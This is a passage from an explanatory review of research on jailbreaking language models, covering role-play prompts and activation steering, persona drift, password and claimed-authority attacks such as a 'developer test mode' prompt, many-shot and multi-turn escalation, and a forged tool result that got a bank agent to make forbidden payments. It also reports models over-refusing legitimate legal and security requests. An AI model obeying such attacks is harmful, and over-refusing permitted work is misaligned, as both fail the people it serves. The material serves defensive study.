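| Group | Score at the request | Score at the start of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Role play removed the refusal | 0.75 to 0.80 | 0.09 to 0.14 |
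| Model still refused | 0.74 to 0.83 | 0.26 to 0.30 |

The scores at the request are high and nearly the same whether or not the model goes on to refuse. By the start of the answer they have dropped in both groups, but more where the refusal disappeared. Chowdhury and colleagues call this pattern *safety-relay attenuation*. The pattern also appeared on HarmBench, with slightly higher scores throughout. The contrast at the start of the answer shrank more where the refusal disappeared in all 20 combinations of model, test set and prompt that allowed a comparison, while its direction changed more in only 13.

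The fall from the first position to the second is weaker evidence than it seems. A language model processes text from left to right, so closing instructions placed after the request can't affect the activations at the request. Part of the high first score therefore comes from the architecture, regardless of what the model "recognises". The gap between the two groups at the start of the answer is more informative, because by then the model has read the same instructions in both groups. That comparison covers three models, since Qwen3-14B never kept a refusal under role play and so had no second group.

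A few further tests showed the same pattern. With reasoning turned on, Qwen3-14B still gave harmful answers to 91.1% of AdvBench requests, down from 97.4%, and the contrast had already weakened before the reasoning began. One of the four prompts raised Llama-3.1-70B's rate of harmful answers from 2.5% to 34.2%. The 8-billion-parameter Llama reached 82.2% with the same prompt in a separate run, so the larger model's size or better training may have helped. Chowdhury and colleagues also tested program-generated role-play prompts, with three attempts for each of 50 requests. At least one attempt succeeded for 46% to 62% of the requests, depending on the model, and the successful attempts had low scores at the start of the answer.

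### Putting the signal back

Chowdhury and colleagues tested whether the weakened signal causes the missing refusals by restoring it. While a model processed a harmful role-play prompt, they added the difference r − d to its activations at the start of the answer, without changing the prompt. At the best settings, Llama again refused all of the AdvBench requests it had stopped refusing under role play, with all four prompts. Gemma refused between 92.3% and 100% of such requests. Qwen2.5 refused at least 99.5% with three prompts and 71.1% with the fourth. Qwen3-14B's results were erratic, with refusals rising by 99 to 100 points with two prompts but only 0.2 points with another.

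These results are best cases, because the team tried many layers and strengths and tested the correction on the same requests it had used to build it. A stricter experiment used 258 AdvBench requests that were not used to build the edits, although for Llama at least 230 of them had appeared in the team's earlier analyses. Each edit countered one part of the prompt by shifting the activations towards their average without that part. In prompts without a persona, countering the scenario cut the rate of harmful answers by 13.2 to 71.7 points across the four models, and countering the closing instructions cut it by 10.9 to 35.0 points. The same kind of edit often had less effect when the prompt also included a persona, and it had almost none in Qwen3-14B.

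So the activations at the start of the answer influence refusal, but editing them to undo the scenario would make a poor defence, because it raised refusals of harmless requests by 33.5 points in Llama and 87.4 points in Gemma.

The results on harmless requests also show that these prompts differ from ordinary role play. In one Llama test with the scenario and closing instructions, the judge rated only 14.3% of the answers to harmless requests as useful, and 57.4% as repetitive, incoherent or irrelevant. Someone writing a detective story with a chat model would not accept such results. The researchers wrote all four prompts, in English and on security themes, so the three parts may contribute differently in prompts that people use for fiction or games.

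The most detailed work covers one model, Llama-3.1-8B, and one of the four prompts. The researchers replaced the outputs of three attention heads with those recorded without the scenario, and harmful answers fell by 56.2 points (95% interval 49.6 to 62.6). Replacing the outputs of random groups of other heads had no such effect. The largest reduction for the closing instructions, 33.3 points, came from a component that processes each token separately.

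Copying the three heads' outputs in the other direction, into a prompt with no scenario, however, raised harmful answers by only 20.5 points, so the heads don't simply switch harmful answers on and off. Chowdhury and colleagues suspected that the heads might respond to the difference between carrying out an activity and analysing it. But rewording the instruction to analyse also changed the results, so what the heads compute is still unknown.

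### Drift from the assistant persona

Lu and colleagues measured how far a model has moved from its usual character, whatever the request. They worked with Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Another language model helped them draw up 275 roles, from gamer to oracle, and five system prompts for each. Under each prompt, the models answered the same 240 questions, giving 1,200 answers per role from each model. Different characters would answer these questions differently, for example when asked what they think of people who take credit for others' work. A judge removed the answers that did not express the role, and the researchers averaged the activations over the rest to get a vector for each role.

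They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most, to these vectors. In all three models, the direction of greatest variation ran from fantastical or theatrical characters, such as the bard and the ghost, to roles such as reviewer and consultant. The default assistant was almost at the reviewer and consultant end, 0.03 away on a scale where the two most extreme roles are 0 and 1. On the next nine directions, it was far from both ends.

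This suggested a simpler measure, the *Assistant Axis*:

axis = (average activation as the default assistant) − (average of the vectors for fully played roles)

Projecting a model's activations onto the axis shows how close the model is to its default persona at any point in a conversation. Much of this structure seems to predate safety training, because Gemma 2's base version had nearly the same main directions as the chat version.

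Moving a model along the axis also changes its behaviour. A model asked to be a lawyer will typically give legal advice while still calling itself an AI. When Lu and colleagues pushed the activations away from the assistant end, models became more likely to take on the role completely and stop identifying as an AI. A stronger push often produced a mystical, theatrical style. Pushing towards the assistant end reinforced helpful and harmless behaviour. The success of persona-based jailbreaks also changed with the position on the axis, which is consistent with those attacks working partly by moving the model out of its default persona.

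A model can drift from its assistant persona without anyone attacking it. Coding and how-to questions kept the models close to that persona, while emotionally vulnerable users and demands that the model reflect on its own workings drew them away. In one simulated conversation with a distressed user, Llama 3.3 70B drifted turn by turn and ended up encouraging suicidal thoughts. Lu and colleagues conclude that training steers a model towards the assistant persona but only loosely tethers it there.

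Their remedy is *activation capping*, which changes activations only when their projection onto the axis leaves a set normal range. For example, if the range started at 4 (an invented number), a token's activation that projected to 6 would stay as it is, and one that projected to 1 would be moved up to 4 along the axis, with its perpendicular components unchanged. Capping reduced harmful and bizarre answers without degrading the models' capabilities, and stabilised the models against persona-based jailbreaks. It also mitigated the harmful turn in the conversation with the distressed user. Because capping edits activations, it requires access to the running model, so a chat user can't switch it off, but anyone who runs their own copy can leave it out.

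Capping should work best against personas that are far from the assistant, such as a rebellious character who boasts of having no rules. The roles in the safety-relay study, by contrast, are sober professionals, two of them analysts, and Lu and colleagues' maps place "analyst" among the roles closest to the assistant end for both Gemma and Qwen. A model could probably play such a role without leaving its normal range. That would also fit the persona's small contribution in the eight-way comparison, where most of the effect came from the scenario and the closing instructions. Neither team tested capping on prompts of this kind, so this is a guess, but it is a reason not to treat persona drift and role framing as the same problem.

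### Strengthening refusal and suppressing the persona

If a persona pulls a model away from refusing, the obvious repair is to strengthen the refusal direction. Bosco and Srinivasan tried this on Falcon-Mamba-7B, an open-weight state-space model, which carries information forward in a running state where a transformer would use attention. They also estimated a persona direction, meaning the change that a DAN-type prompt makes to the activations for a harmful request. They could then strengthen refusal, suppress the persona, or do both:

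| Change to Falcon-Mamba-7B | Persona attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 81.5% |
| Strengthen refusal | 38.0% |
| Suppress the persona | 79.5% |
| Both | 17.5% |

Suppressing the persona alone lowers the attack success rate by only 2 points, but it lowers the rate by a further 20.5 points once refusal has been strengthened. Bosco and Srinivasan explain this by what the model wrote when they had strengthened refusal only. With a multi-layer version of that edit, which left 30.0% of attacks successful, 169 of 200 answers opened with a refusal-style disclaimer, up from 13 without the edit. But at least 28 of those answers then went on to help. They attribute this to the persona, which was still in the prompt and drew the model back into character as the answer continued.

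This complicates Qi and colleagues' account of shallow safety alignment. Under a persona prompt, an answer that opens with a refusal is less likely to stay safe than it was in their experiments, so a test based only on the opening words would count some harmful answers as refusals.

The 17.5% applies only to Falcon-Mamba-7B, and results elsewhere vary widely. On Mistral-7B, a transformer, strengthening refusal alone raised the persona attack's success rate from 63.5% to 78.0% in one set-up. In another, strengthening refusal and suppressing the persona together lowered it from 86.0% to 51.0%. Against a stronger persona attack on the same model, the success rate fell from 97.0% to 77.0% with stronger refusal, to 96.0% with the persona suppressed, and to 5.0% with both, though the 5.0% comes from a single run.

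The effect of changing the two directions depends on where in the model one estimates and applies them. Each layer adds its output to a running total passed through the network. In Mistral-7B's running total, the persona and refusal directions have a cosine similarity of 0.74, so removing the persona direction also removes about half of any push towards refusal (0.74 squared is 0.55). The stronger attack still succeeded every time when the combined change was applied there. In the output of the attention components, before it joins the total, the similarity is close to zero, so changing one direction has little effect on the other.

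The method failed on the other two architectures. On RWKV-6, strengthening refusal lowered the attack's success rate from 19.0% to 8.0%, but suppressing the persona raised it to 77.5%, and doing both raised it to 57.0%. These figures come from bypassing the classifier meant to trigger the changes, because the persona prompt had stopped it from firing. On Zamba2-7B, which mixes attention with state-space layers, the two changes together raised the attack's success rate from 0% to 8.3%. Llama-3.1-8B could not serve as a test of the stronger attack because that attack succeeded only 1.0% of the time with no added defence.

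Bosco and Srinivasan describe the two-direction change as specific to persona attacks and say it must be calibrated for each model. They did not test it on any reasoning models. On Falcon-Mamba-7B, they found that strengthening refusal whenever the classifier fired worked no better than returning a fixed refusal message, so an operator with a classifier that good could simply use the message.

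## Secret phrases and claimed authority

Unlike role framing, which gives the model a new identity, a secret-phrase prompt presents the user as someone else, such as a tester, a developer or someone with clearance. It sounds plausible because real passwords exist, and a model can respond to one in two quite different ways.

Suppose a works canteen runs a chatbot and wants to keep Friday's lunch menu private. A user types that the code word is "marigold" and asks what's for lunch. The same message could be any of three things:

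- *An operator's password.* The canteen's system message contains the menu and tells the model to reveal it only to someone who gives the word "marigold". The model can compare the user's word with the one in the system message.
- *A trained password.* No message mentions "marigold", but somebody trained the model to discuss the menu when that word appears. The model has nothing to compare. The word changes its behaviour because training linked the two.
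- *An announced privilege.* The system message says only to keep the menu private, and the word played no part in training. The user invented it or copied it from a forum, so it should make no difference.

If the chatbot reveals the menu after a user enters a "secret code", the user can't tell from the reply whether the developer hid a password in the model or the model treated a false claim as true. The user may wrongly conclude that there is a hidden password.

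### Passwords in the system message

Sam, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Language Model Reasoning about Confidential Information*, found that models often fail to check an operator's password correctly, even though the password and the user's attempt are both in the text they receive. Their benchmark, PasswordEval, has 500 scenarios written by GPT-4o. In each, the system message contains a password and a piece of confidential information, such as the secret ingredient of a dish. The model must give the information only to a user who supplies the password, and must never reveal the password itself.

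Each scenario has one request with the right password and one without it. A program scores the answers by looking for exact matches:

- without the password, the answer must contain neither the information nor the password;
- with the password, the answer must contain the information.

An answer that gives the secret away in different words would therefore count as keeping it.

Sam and colleagues also repeated the requests using a fixed text to pressure the model. The text tells the model to fulfil every request, says that no password rule applies and presents the conversation as fictional. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for some of the models.

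| Model | No password, plain | No password, pressure | Right password, plain | Right password, pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 99.4 | 50.6 | 58.4 | 72.8 |
| Qwen-3 8B | 85.8 | 11.8 | 88.0 | 85.0 |
| Qwen-3 14B | 94.4 | 15.0 | 92.6 | 90.0 |
| GPT-4o | 100.0 | 100.0 | 83.4 | 37.8 |
| o3 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 90.2 | 90.2 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 100.0 | 40.4 | 94.8 | 95.8 |

A model that refused everybody would score 100% without the password and 0% with it. GPT-4o moved in that direction under pressure, keeping every secret but turning away most users who had the right password. The open-weight models moved the other way. When users without the password denied that the rule applied and used the other pressure tactics, Qwen-3 14B leaked the information, the password or both in 85% of cases.

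Even without pressure, some small models revealed the password more often than the confidential information it protected. Qwen-3 4B revealed the password to 36.0% of users who didn't have it and the confidential information to only 1.6%. Revealing the password is hardly safer, because the user can type it in the next message.

Turning on reasoning didn't reliably help. It raised Qwen-3 14B's score with password holders from 88.6% to 91.6%, but made Qwen-3 8B leak the password considerably more. The reasoning traces often contained the password when the final answer did not. The team limited reasoning models to 400 tokens per response, which may have cut some responses short.

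OpenAI ran related tests on the gpt-oss models. In some, the system or developer message contained a password to keep secret or a phrase the model must never write, and the user tried to trick the model into producing it. In another, the system message forbade the model to say "access granted" unless a secret condition was met, and the user tried to make it say so anyway. These are the percentages of tests passed:

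| Test | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a password secret (system message) | 96.5 | 94.7 | 98.2 |
| Keep a password secret (developer message) | 100.0 | 94.6 | 94.7 |
| Never write a phrase (system message) | 91.2 | 79.3 | 93.7 |
| Never write a phrase (developer message) | 90.9 | 66.1 | 91.2 |
| Withhold "access granted" until the condition is met | 78.0 | 63.9 | 91.7 |

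The last test is the closest to the canteen's rule, and both gpt-oss models did worst on it. The password tests measure only whether the model keeps the password secret. A model that refused to discuss passwords at all would pass them, but it would be useless to a canteen worker who knows the password.

Sam and colleagues recommend leaving this kind of check to ordinary software, which does it without error. The canteen could have a login page check the word, and add the menu to the system message only if the word is correct. A user who hadn't logged in then couldn't get the menu from the model, whatever they typed, because it wouldn't be in the model's context.

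### Passwords built in by training

Training can build a response to a password into a model's weights. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. They needed models with known hidden abilities to study whether safety testers could uncover what a model can do but doesn't show. The tasks included programming, mathematics and multiple-choice exams.

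A little further training restored the hidden abilities, even when it never used the password. On tasks with long answers, a single good example was often enough to recover most of the lost performance, although the multiple-choice exam took a few hundred. Examples from one subject also restored performance in others, including subjects locked with a different password. So a trained password gives little protection against someone who has the weights and good examples to train on. Greenblatt and colleagues didn't try to make their locks resist jailbreaks, and they say the models are a poor test of prompt-based methods.

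*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) tests whether wording alone can open a password lock from earlier research, which the paper uses as a comparison for its own method. The models had learned to give reckless advice about extreme sports or personal finance, and the lock was meant to confine that advice to prompts containing the password. The operator would forbid the password so that users could never trigger the advice.

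A judge model scored how dangerous the answers were, from 0 to 1. Qwen3.6-27B averaged 0.82 on sports with the password and 0.14 without it, so the lock worked as long as users typed either the exact password or none. But altered spellings and some wrong passwords also opened it. Across the six combinations of model and topic, the most effective of these produced scores 0.14 to 0.55 higher than those of the original model, which had never learned the reckless advice. A filter that standardised spelling before blocking the password didn't solve the problem. With OLMo-3.1-32B, the sentence that normally surrounded the password could bring the advice back even when the password was removed. That lock was already weak, since OLMo scored 0.50 on sports without the password and 0.65 with it.

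A login page rejects a password with one wrong letter because it checks for an exact match. A model trained to respond to a secret phrase may also respond to similar phrases, because training teaches it to respond to a kind of input. In the canteen example, "Marigold!" or even "buttercup" might get the model to show the menu. So a phrase can affect a model even if nobody trained the model on that phrase.

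### Privileges that users announce

A user's claim to have a password can work even when no password was set in the system message or trained into the weights. In May 2026, researchers at FAR.AI, an AI safety organisation, tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight reasoning model, through its developer's hosted service. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) reports that the model blocked every harmful request they made plainly, on topics covering cyberattacks, terrorism, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

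A prompt that simulated a developer test mode without restrictions succeeded 100% of the time and needed only the user's message. Somebody else had published it on social media for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2, and it worked unchanged on the new one. A different prompt, which invented a privileged user with special authorisation, succeeded 99.6% of the time. The team estimated that an attacker would need about 15 minutes for the test-mode prompt and 45 for the privileged-user prompt.

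The invented identity is less clearly an unsupported claim by a user, because that attack also used the system message. Under the instruction hierarchy, a real operator would use the system message to say which users have special rights, so a model that has learned the hierarchy well has some reason to accept claims made there. It should still have refused, since an operator's authority doesn't extend to help with weapons. Someone with only a chat box couldn't have used this attack as tested, but could have used the test-mode prompt.

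The jump from 0% to 100% shows that testers could learn almost nothing about how the model would handle a false claim from its refusals of plain requests. The claim may not have caused the jump alone, because Struppek and colleagues tested the test-mode prompt only as a complete jailbreak. The role-play experiments showed that parts of a prompt can have a large effect together even when each has little effect separately.

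A stated purpose can also affect whether a model complies, even when the user claims no special rights. In a pilot test in 2026, researchers sent 27 models, 23 of them open-weight, requests for help with terrorist activity and varied the reason given. Some versions stated a wish to cause harm, some gave no purpose and some said the user was a researcher. Changing the reason from harm to research, with the same technical content, raised compliance from 17% to 42%. The test used no other jailbreak tactics and no follow-up messages. Part of that gap comes from models refusing users who say they mean harm. An attacker can leave that out, so the gap overstates how much a false research claim would raise compliance compared with giving no purpose.

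### Why a model can't check

When a user claims to be a nurse, the model receives only text. If a nurse and a schoolboy send exactly the same conversation, the model computes the same probabilities for its answer, so it can't treat the honest user differently from the liar. Asking for more detail doesn't solve this, because a liar can supply it too.

Abbas and Xu (2026), in *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer*, tested whether models act on this limitation. They told five models that the user was one of their developers, and none accepted the claim. They then asked each model to write a test to distinguish a developer from an ordinary user. Claude refused on the grounds that it could not check the answers. ChatGPT wrote questions but maintained that good answers would show knowledge, not identity. Qwen3.7-Plus, Mistral Medium 3.5 and Llama 3.2 wrote questions, graded the answers and accepted the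 user as a developer. The answers combined public information with technical explanations prepared in advance.

The three models had no record of what a real developer would say, so they judged the answers by how plausible they sounded. A harder quiz wouldn't help, because someone can learn the answers from public documents or get them from another model, and even an answer that only an insider could know doesn't show who typed it. Authentication requires checking evidence against something trusted outside the conversation, such as an account system or a cryptographic key.

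Accepting the false identity didn't lead to a jailbreak in these conversations. Qwen and Mistral answered that the user's new status gave no extra access. This is weak evidence, because the researchers asked the models whether their behaviour would change instead of testing a range of requests that the models would normally refuse. Llama claimed to see details of the system it was running on, some of them wrong, but still refused to reveal keys or other secrets. The study covers five models and describes a single course of conversation for each, so it shows that a model can accept a false identity but not how often this happens.

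Abbas and Xu describe a larger risk in software agents. If an agent summarises the conversation and stores "user: developer, verified" in its memory, a later step might treat that note as fact and allow an action because of it. They didn't observe this. They recommend that no text from a user or a model should be able to create or change a record of who somebody is.

### Why models believe claims anyway

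Most of what users say about themselves is harmless and probably true, and a good assistant uses it. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026) compared answers to the same mental-health questions from people who presented themselves as clinicians, caregivers or patients. Across 41 models, 95% of answers to caregivers and patients recommended consulting a professional, compared with 66% of answers to clinicians. Every model showed this pattern. None of them could check who was a clinician, but advice to consult a professional isn't much use to a psychiatrist.

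*Food Noise & False Safety* (2026), which examines risky requests about eating disorders, found that a false claim of professional authority made a Qwen model substantially more compliant, while a Gemma model still refused most of the time.

Models also defer to claims of authority on matters of fact. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) took trivia questions that models had answered correctly and added a note saying that a "verified source" gave a different answer. Seven of the eight models switched to a wrong answer on between 45% and 88% of these questions, and models followed the note more often when the source sounded more authoritative. The models had no source to consult, only the note's claim that one existed. These results may not extend to safety rules, because a model might defer to sources about facts without deferring to users about permissions.

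Competing objectives are one explanation for why a claim of special permission can weaken a refusal, since the claim makes the harmful answer look like the one that follows instructions. The instruction hierarchy should settle the conflict, because users can't grant permissions beyond their own. But the model has to recognize that the "test mode" comes from the user, however official it sounds.

### When a claim makes refusal more likely

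Claims of authority can make some models refuse more often. Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More*, tested four small open-weight models of the kind a law firm might run locally to keep case files private. They used 1,000 harmless prompts on sensitive subjects such as violence and crime, and added a statement that the user was either a defence lawyer or legal counsel at a supreme court. In English, both statements significantly raised refusals in Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 4 E4B and Apertus 8B, and the supreme court statement usually had the larger effect. Refusals barely changed in Qwen 3 8B, which refused only 21 of the 1,000 prompts at baseline.

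The effect also appeared when the team asked the models to extract key information from the facts sections of real Swiss court judgments. With the supreme-court statement, Llama's refusal rate in English rose from 18.8% to 69.0%. Apertus's rose from 1.1% to 19.3% on French passages, but only from 0.8% to 2.5% on German ones. This difference between languages suggests uneven safety training, since a general tendency to refuse lawyers' requests wouldn't explain it.

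Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, which used 2,390 prompts that students had written while defending computer systems in an official competition. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B, all from 2024, refused 21.8% of the prompts that mentioned authorisation or the competition and 11.6% of the others. People may mention authorisation mostly when a request is sensitive, so this difference alone doesn't show that the mentions caused refusals. But when the researchers removed the mentions from the same tasks, refusals fell to 13.7%.

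Prompts that mentioned authorisation and also used words such as "exploit" had the highest refusal rate, 50.0%. Judging from the other published percentages, there were only about ten such prompts, so one or two different responses would change that rate substantially.

Campbell and colleagues suggest two explanations. The models may take a justification as a sign that the request needs one, or they may have learned from safety training that attackers often claim to be authorised. If the second is right, training against false claims has also taught these models to distrust true ones. The results could also depend more on the model than on the claim. Gemma was more inclined to refuse than Qwen in both the legal and eating-disorder studies, although the two studies may not have used the same versions of the models.

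There is little evidence about the effect of secret phrases on their own, because none of these studies compares harmful requests with and without a code word while keeping everything else the same. The pressure text in PasswordEval combines its denial of the password rule with other tactics. Kucherenko and colleagues tested a statement that the usual content restrictions didn't apply, which is close to an announced test mode, but only on harmless prompts. The statement sharply raised refusals in some models and had little effect in others. It is unknown whether a particular code word has any effect that an equally official-sounding sentence wouldn't have.

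### What disbelief would cost

If a model ignored every claim about who the user is, secret phrases would be useless, but the model would also treat nurses like patients and security staff like burglars. This would mostly hurt honest users, since an attacker with some skill can switch to a model whose refusals somebody has already removed.

A small calculation shows when believing a claim is reasonable. Let p be the share of people making the claim who are honest, b the benefit of helping one of them, and h the harm of helping a liar. Believing everyone does more good than harm if

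p × b > (1 − p) × h

If 95% of the people who say they are nurses really are, believing them is worthwhile as long as the harm from helping a liar is less than 19 times the benefit of helping a nurse. That's plausible for a question about the usual dose of a common painkiller. For help with a weapon that could kill thousands, no realistic share of honest people would be high enough. The model can't check the claim in either case, but believing a false one does far more harm in the second.

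The share of people who make a claim honestly also depends on what the claim gets them. Few people have a reason to lie about being a nurse if everyone gets the same answer. Once word spreads that a certain phrase removes a model's limits, most people who type it will want them removed. Even before that, very few people who type a phrase such as "developer test mode" into a public chat box are honest, because real developers can change the system message or the model itself.

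A user who tells the canteen's chatbot that she is the head cook may be telling the truth, but the system message made no exception for cooks. If the canteen wants to make one, it can check her login and put the result in the system message. Until then, the chatbot can tell her that it can't share the menu but the kitchen probably can.

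## Staged conversations and who the model thinks is speaking

A staged conversation makes a harmful answer look like the next step in a dialogue that is already going smoothly. In *gradual steering*, the user starts with harmless questions and moves over several turns towards one the model would have refused at the outset. With *invented turns*, the user writes a conversation that never happened, including the model's supposed replies, and sends it as a single message.

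The canteen's chatbot could face either. One user might ask how the kitchen plans its menus, then what it usually buys for the end of the week, and only then what's for lunch on Friday. Another might paste in a made-up exchange in which the chatbot has already revealed the menus for Monday to Thursday, and ask it to carry on.

Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, write a model's reply at turn t as

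rₜ = M(qₜ | Hₜ₋₁)

where M is the model, qₜ is the user's latest message and Hₜ₋₁ is the conversation up to that point. In gradual steering, H fills up with replies that the model really gave. With invented turns, H is empty and the false history is all inside q₁, under the user's role tag. A model that went strictly by the tags would treat that history as something the user had typed.

### Many-shot prompting and gradual escalation

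Researchers described both kinds of staging in 2024. Anil and colleagues reported *many-shot jailbreaking*, in which the attacker fills a long prompt with invented questions and harmful answers before the real request. Russinovich, Salem and Eldan described *Crescendo*, in which the attacker gradually escalates over real turns.

*What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that the total length of a many-shot jailbreak prompt mattered more than the number of examples in it. The study tested open-weight Llama and Qwen models with prompts of up to 128,000 tokens, about the length of a novel, on 50 requests that models refused when asked plainly. As the prompt grew, the success rate rose, fell and rose again. Harmless examples worked about as well as harmful ones, and in the Llama models they worked better. The usual explanation for many-shot jailbreaking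 is in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a pattern from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. That doesn't fully explain these results, because it predicts that more examples should help and that harmful examples should work better than harmless ones.

Kim and colleagues conclude that long prompts make safety behaviour inconsistent whatever they contain. But most of their tests also included a role-framing instruction. With an ordinary safe instruction instead, the models mostly resisted until the prompt approached the greatest length they support. Length therefore seems to weaken refusals when something else is already weakening them. Unlike Anil and colleagues, Kim and colleagues did not find that examples on varied topics worked better, possibly because they took their examples from public datasets instead of generating new ones.

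### Measurements over several turns

The most quoted figures for open-weight models come from Cisco, which sells AI security products. Chang, Conley and colleagues (2025), in *Death by a Thousand Prompts*, tested eight models with single messages and with conversations. These are the attack success rates:

| Model | Single message | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large-2 | 21.97% | 92.78% |
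| Llama 3.3-70B | 16.70% | 87.02% |
| Qwen3-32B | 12.70% | 86.18% |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | 18.07% | 79.65% |
| Phi-4 | 6.35% | 54.20% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 7.42% | 48.36% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 6.35% | 39.66% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 15.33% | 25.86% |

The averages are 13% and 64%. Chang and colleagues describe a 2-fold to 10-fold increase, though the rates in the table differ by factors of 1.7 to 8.5.

The two columns measure different sets of attacks. For the first, Chang and colleagues sent each model 1,024 prompts from Cisco's collection. For the second, they chose 96 harmful aims and had GPT-3.5 Turbo pursue them over 5 to 10 turns, adapting each message to the target model's last answer. GPT-3.5 Turbo also judged whether it had succeeded. The two sets differed in topic, wording and the number of chances to succeed, and any of these could account for part of the gap.

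The table is more useful for comparing models. Attacks succeeded equally often on Phi-4 and gpt-oss-20b with single messages, but Phi-4's rate was about 15 percentage points higher in conversations. Gemma-3-1B had one of the higher rates on single messages and by far the lowest in conversations. Chang and colleagues attribute the low conversation rate to Google's attention to safety, but Gemma-3-1B is also the smallest model tested, and some of its answers may have been too poor to count as harmful help. The choice of tactic mattered much less than the choice of model. On gpt-oss-20b, each of the five tactics succeeded between 36% and 43% of the time.

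Attacks don't always succeed more often in conversations than in single messages. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), a later Cisco study of 15 closed models, found that the success rate was 55 points higher in conversations for Gemini 3 Pro but 35 points lower for Amazon's Nova Lite. A drop that large suggests that the conversations weren't just the same attacks with extra chances to succeed.

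In *When the Chain of Thought Knows Better*, Kasu, Lukas and Poppi (2026) tested three small open-weight reasoning models in 15-turn conversations. Another model pressed each of them for dangerous technical information, and three judge models labelled the reasoning and the answer separately at every turn. When the system message didn't mention monitoring, 13.3% of answers from Phi-4-mini-reasoning were unsafe, compared with 31.6% from a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model and 50.7% from Qwen3-4B-Thinking.

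Qwen's reasoning stayed safe but its answer was harmful in up to 13.8% of turns, depending on what the system message said about monitoring. Once Qwen had given such an answer, it could keep repeating it for the rest of the conversation, because each unsafe reply in a real conversation joins the history that the model continues. One early failure can therefore produce a long run of unsafe turns, so the percentages are a poor guide to how many conversations went wrong. The study covers only one kind of request, and its judges were themselves small models.

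*JMedEthicBench* (2026), a benchmark for Japanese language models, found that the median safety score in medical conversations fell from about 9.5 on the first turn to 6.5 on the second and 5.5 on the third. All the drops were statistically significant. The models may have become less cautious as the conversations went on, or the later turns may have contained riskier requests.

Lu and colleagues also studied users who escalated slowly in their work on persona drift. Activation capping reduced the harmful behaviour in these conversations too, but they tested it by replaying the same user messages. Replayed messages can't change in response to the more cautious answers, so the test doesn't show how well capping would work against someone who kept trying.

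### More turns or more attempts?

A user who sends ten messages has ten chances to get a harmful answer, whether or not the messages build on one another. To separate the effect of conversation from the effect of repeated attempts, researchers would have to compare ten messages in one conversation with ten messages sent in separate new chats, using the same request and the same judge. None of the studies in this section does exactly that, but some isolate part of the effect.

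Zhang and colleagues ran five published multi-turn methods on 159 harmful requests under equal conditions. They compared a budget of up to 50 messages with a limit of 10 messages and no restarts. On Llama-3-8B, the tighter limit cut one method's success rate from 76.6% to 45.3% and another's from 52.2% to 25.2%. Much of these two methods' success had come from being able to start again. The success rate of gradual escalation hardly changed, falling from 61.0% to 57.9%, so it doesn't seem to depend on many attempts.

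The choice of judge mattered even more for some methods. One method's success rate on Llama-3-70B was 92.5% with its own judge but 23.3% when three judges had to agree. Because Zhang and colleagues tested no single-message attacks, their results can't show whether ten separate messages would have worked as well as a ten-message conversation.

*MultiBreak* (2026) compares conversations with single messages, allowing one attempt at each. The conversations succeeded more often than single adversarial prompts written for the same harmful aims, and the gap grew with the number of turns. This is the best evidence here that using several turns itself raises the success rate. However, a six-turn conversation counts as one attempt even though the user sends six messages. The single prompts also all came from one automatic method, and a better method might have narrowed the gap. Each conversation length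 had its own set of requests, so differences between the sets may partly explain why the gap grew.

Uchibeke (2026), in *APort Vault*, tested the same attacks with and without the conversation that led up to them. The attacks came from a public contest with a $6,500 prize pool, in which people tried to talk a simulated bank's AI agent into making payments that its rules forbade. Uchibeke replayed their attempts on 14 models, sending either the final message alone or the person's whole sequence of messages.

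Nearly all the difference came from one trick, in which some contestants typed a false tool result into their own messages saying that the bank's verification tool had already approved the recipient. This produced one forbidden payment in 532 tests with the final message alone and 111 in 1,441 tests with the whole sequence, spread over seven models that included DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3. All the other attacks together produced 9 forbidden payments in about 38,800 tests with the final message alone and 19 in about 36,100 with the whole sequence.

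Even the jump from 1 to 111 may not show the effect of context. The 532 tests correspond to 38 attempts on 14 models, while the 1,441 cover all 103 attempts that used the trick. In the other 65 attempts, the false result was presumably in an earlier message, so cutting the conversation also removed the trick. The 103 attempts came from only eight sessions, and the study covers only payments. Uchibeke's company makes the payment check that the study evaluates. The check ignored the conversation, compared each recipient with the approved list, and blocked every forbidden payment.

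Extra turns therefore seem to help most when they leave something in the context that the model later relies on, such as its own unsafe answer or a false record of what happened. A false record can work only if the model treats text the user typed as coming from somewhere else.

### Role confusion

In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) argue that models often infer who wrote a text from how it sounds and not from its role tag, which they call *role confusion*. To measure it, they built *role probes*, simple classifiers that use a model's activations to estimate which role the model assigns to each token.

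Ye and colleagues trained the probe on passages of ordinary web text, putting each passage, word for word, under each of five tags: system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool. Because the words were identical, the probe could distinguish the roles only by the tag's effect on the activations. In ordinary conversations, text under a user tag nearly always sounds like a user, and text under a reasoning tag sounds like reasoning, so a probe trained on them could learn to recognize the style rather than the tag.

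For each token, the probe gives five probabilities that add up to 1. Ye and colleagues call the probability of the reasoning role *CoTness*, from "chain of thought":

CoTness(t) = P(reasoning | hₜ)

where hₜ stands for the model's activations at token t. In a typical probe of this kind, each role gets a score s, and its probability is eˢ divided by the sum of that quantity over all five roles. If reasoning scores 3 and the other roles score 0, for example, CoTness is 20.1 / (20.1 + 4), or 83%. *Userness* and *Toolness* are the same measure for the user and tool roles.

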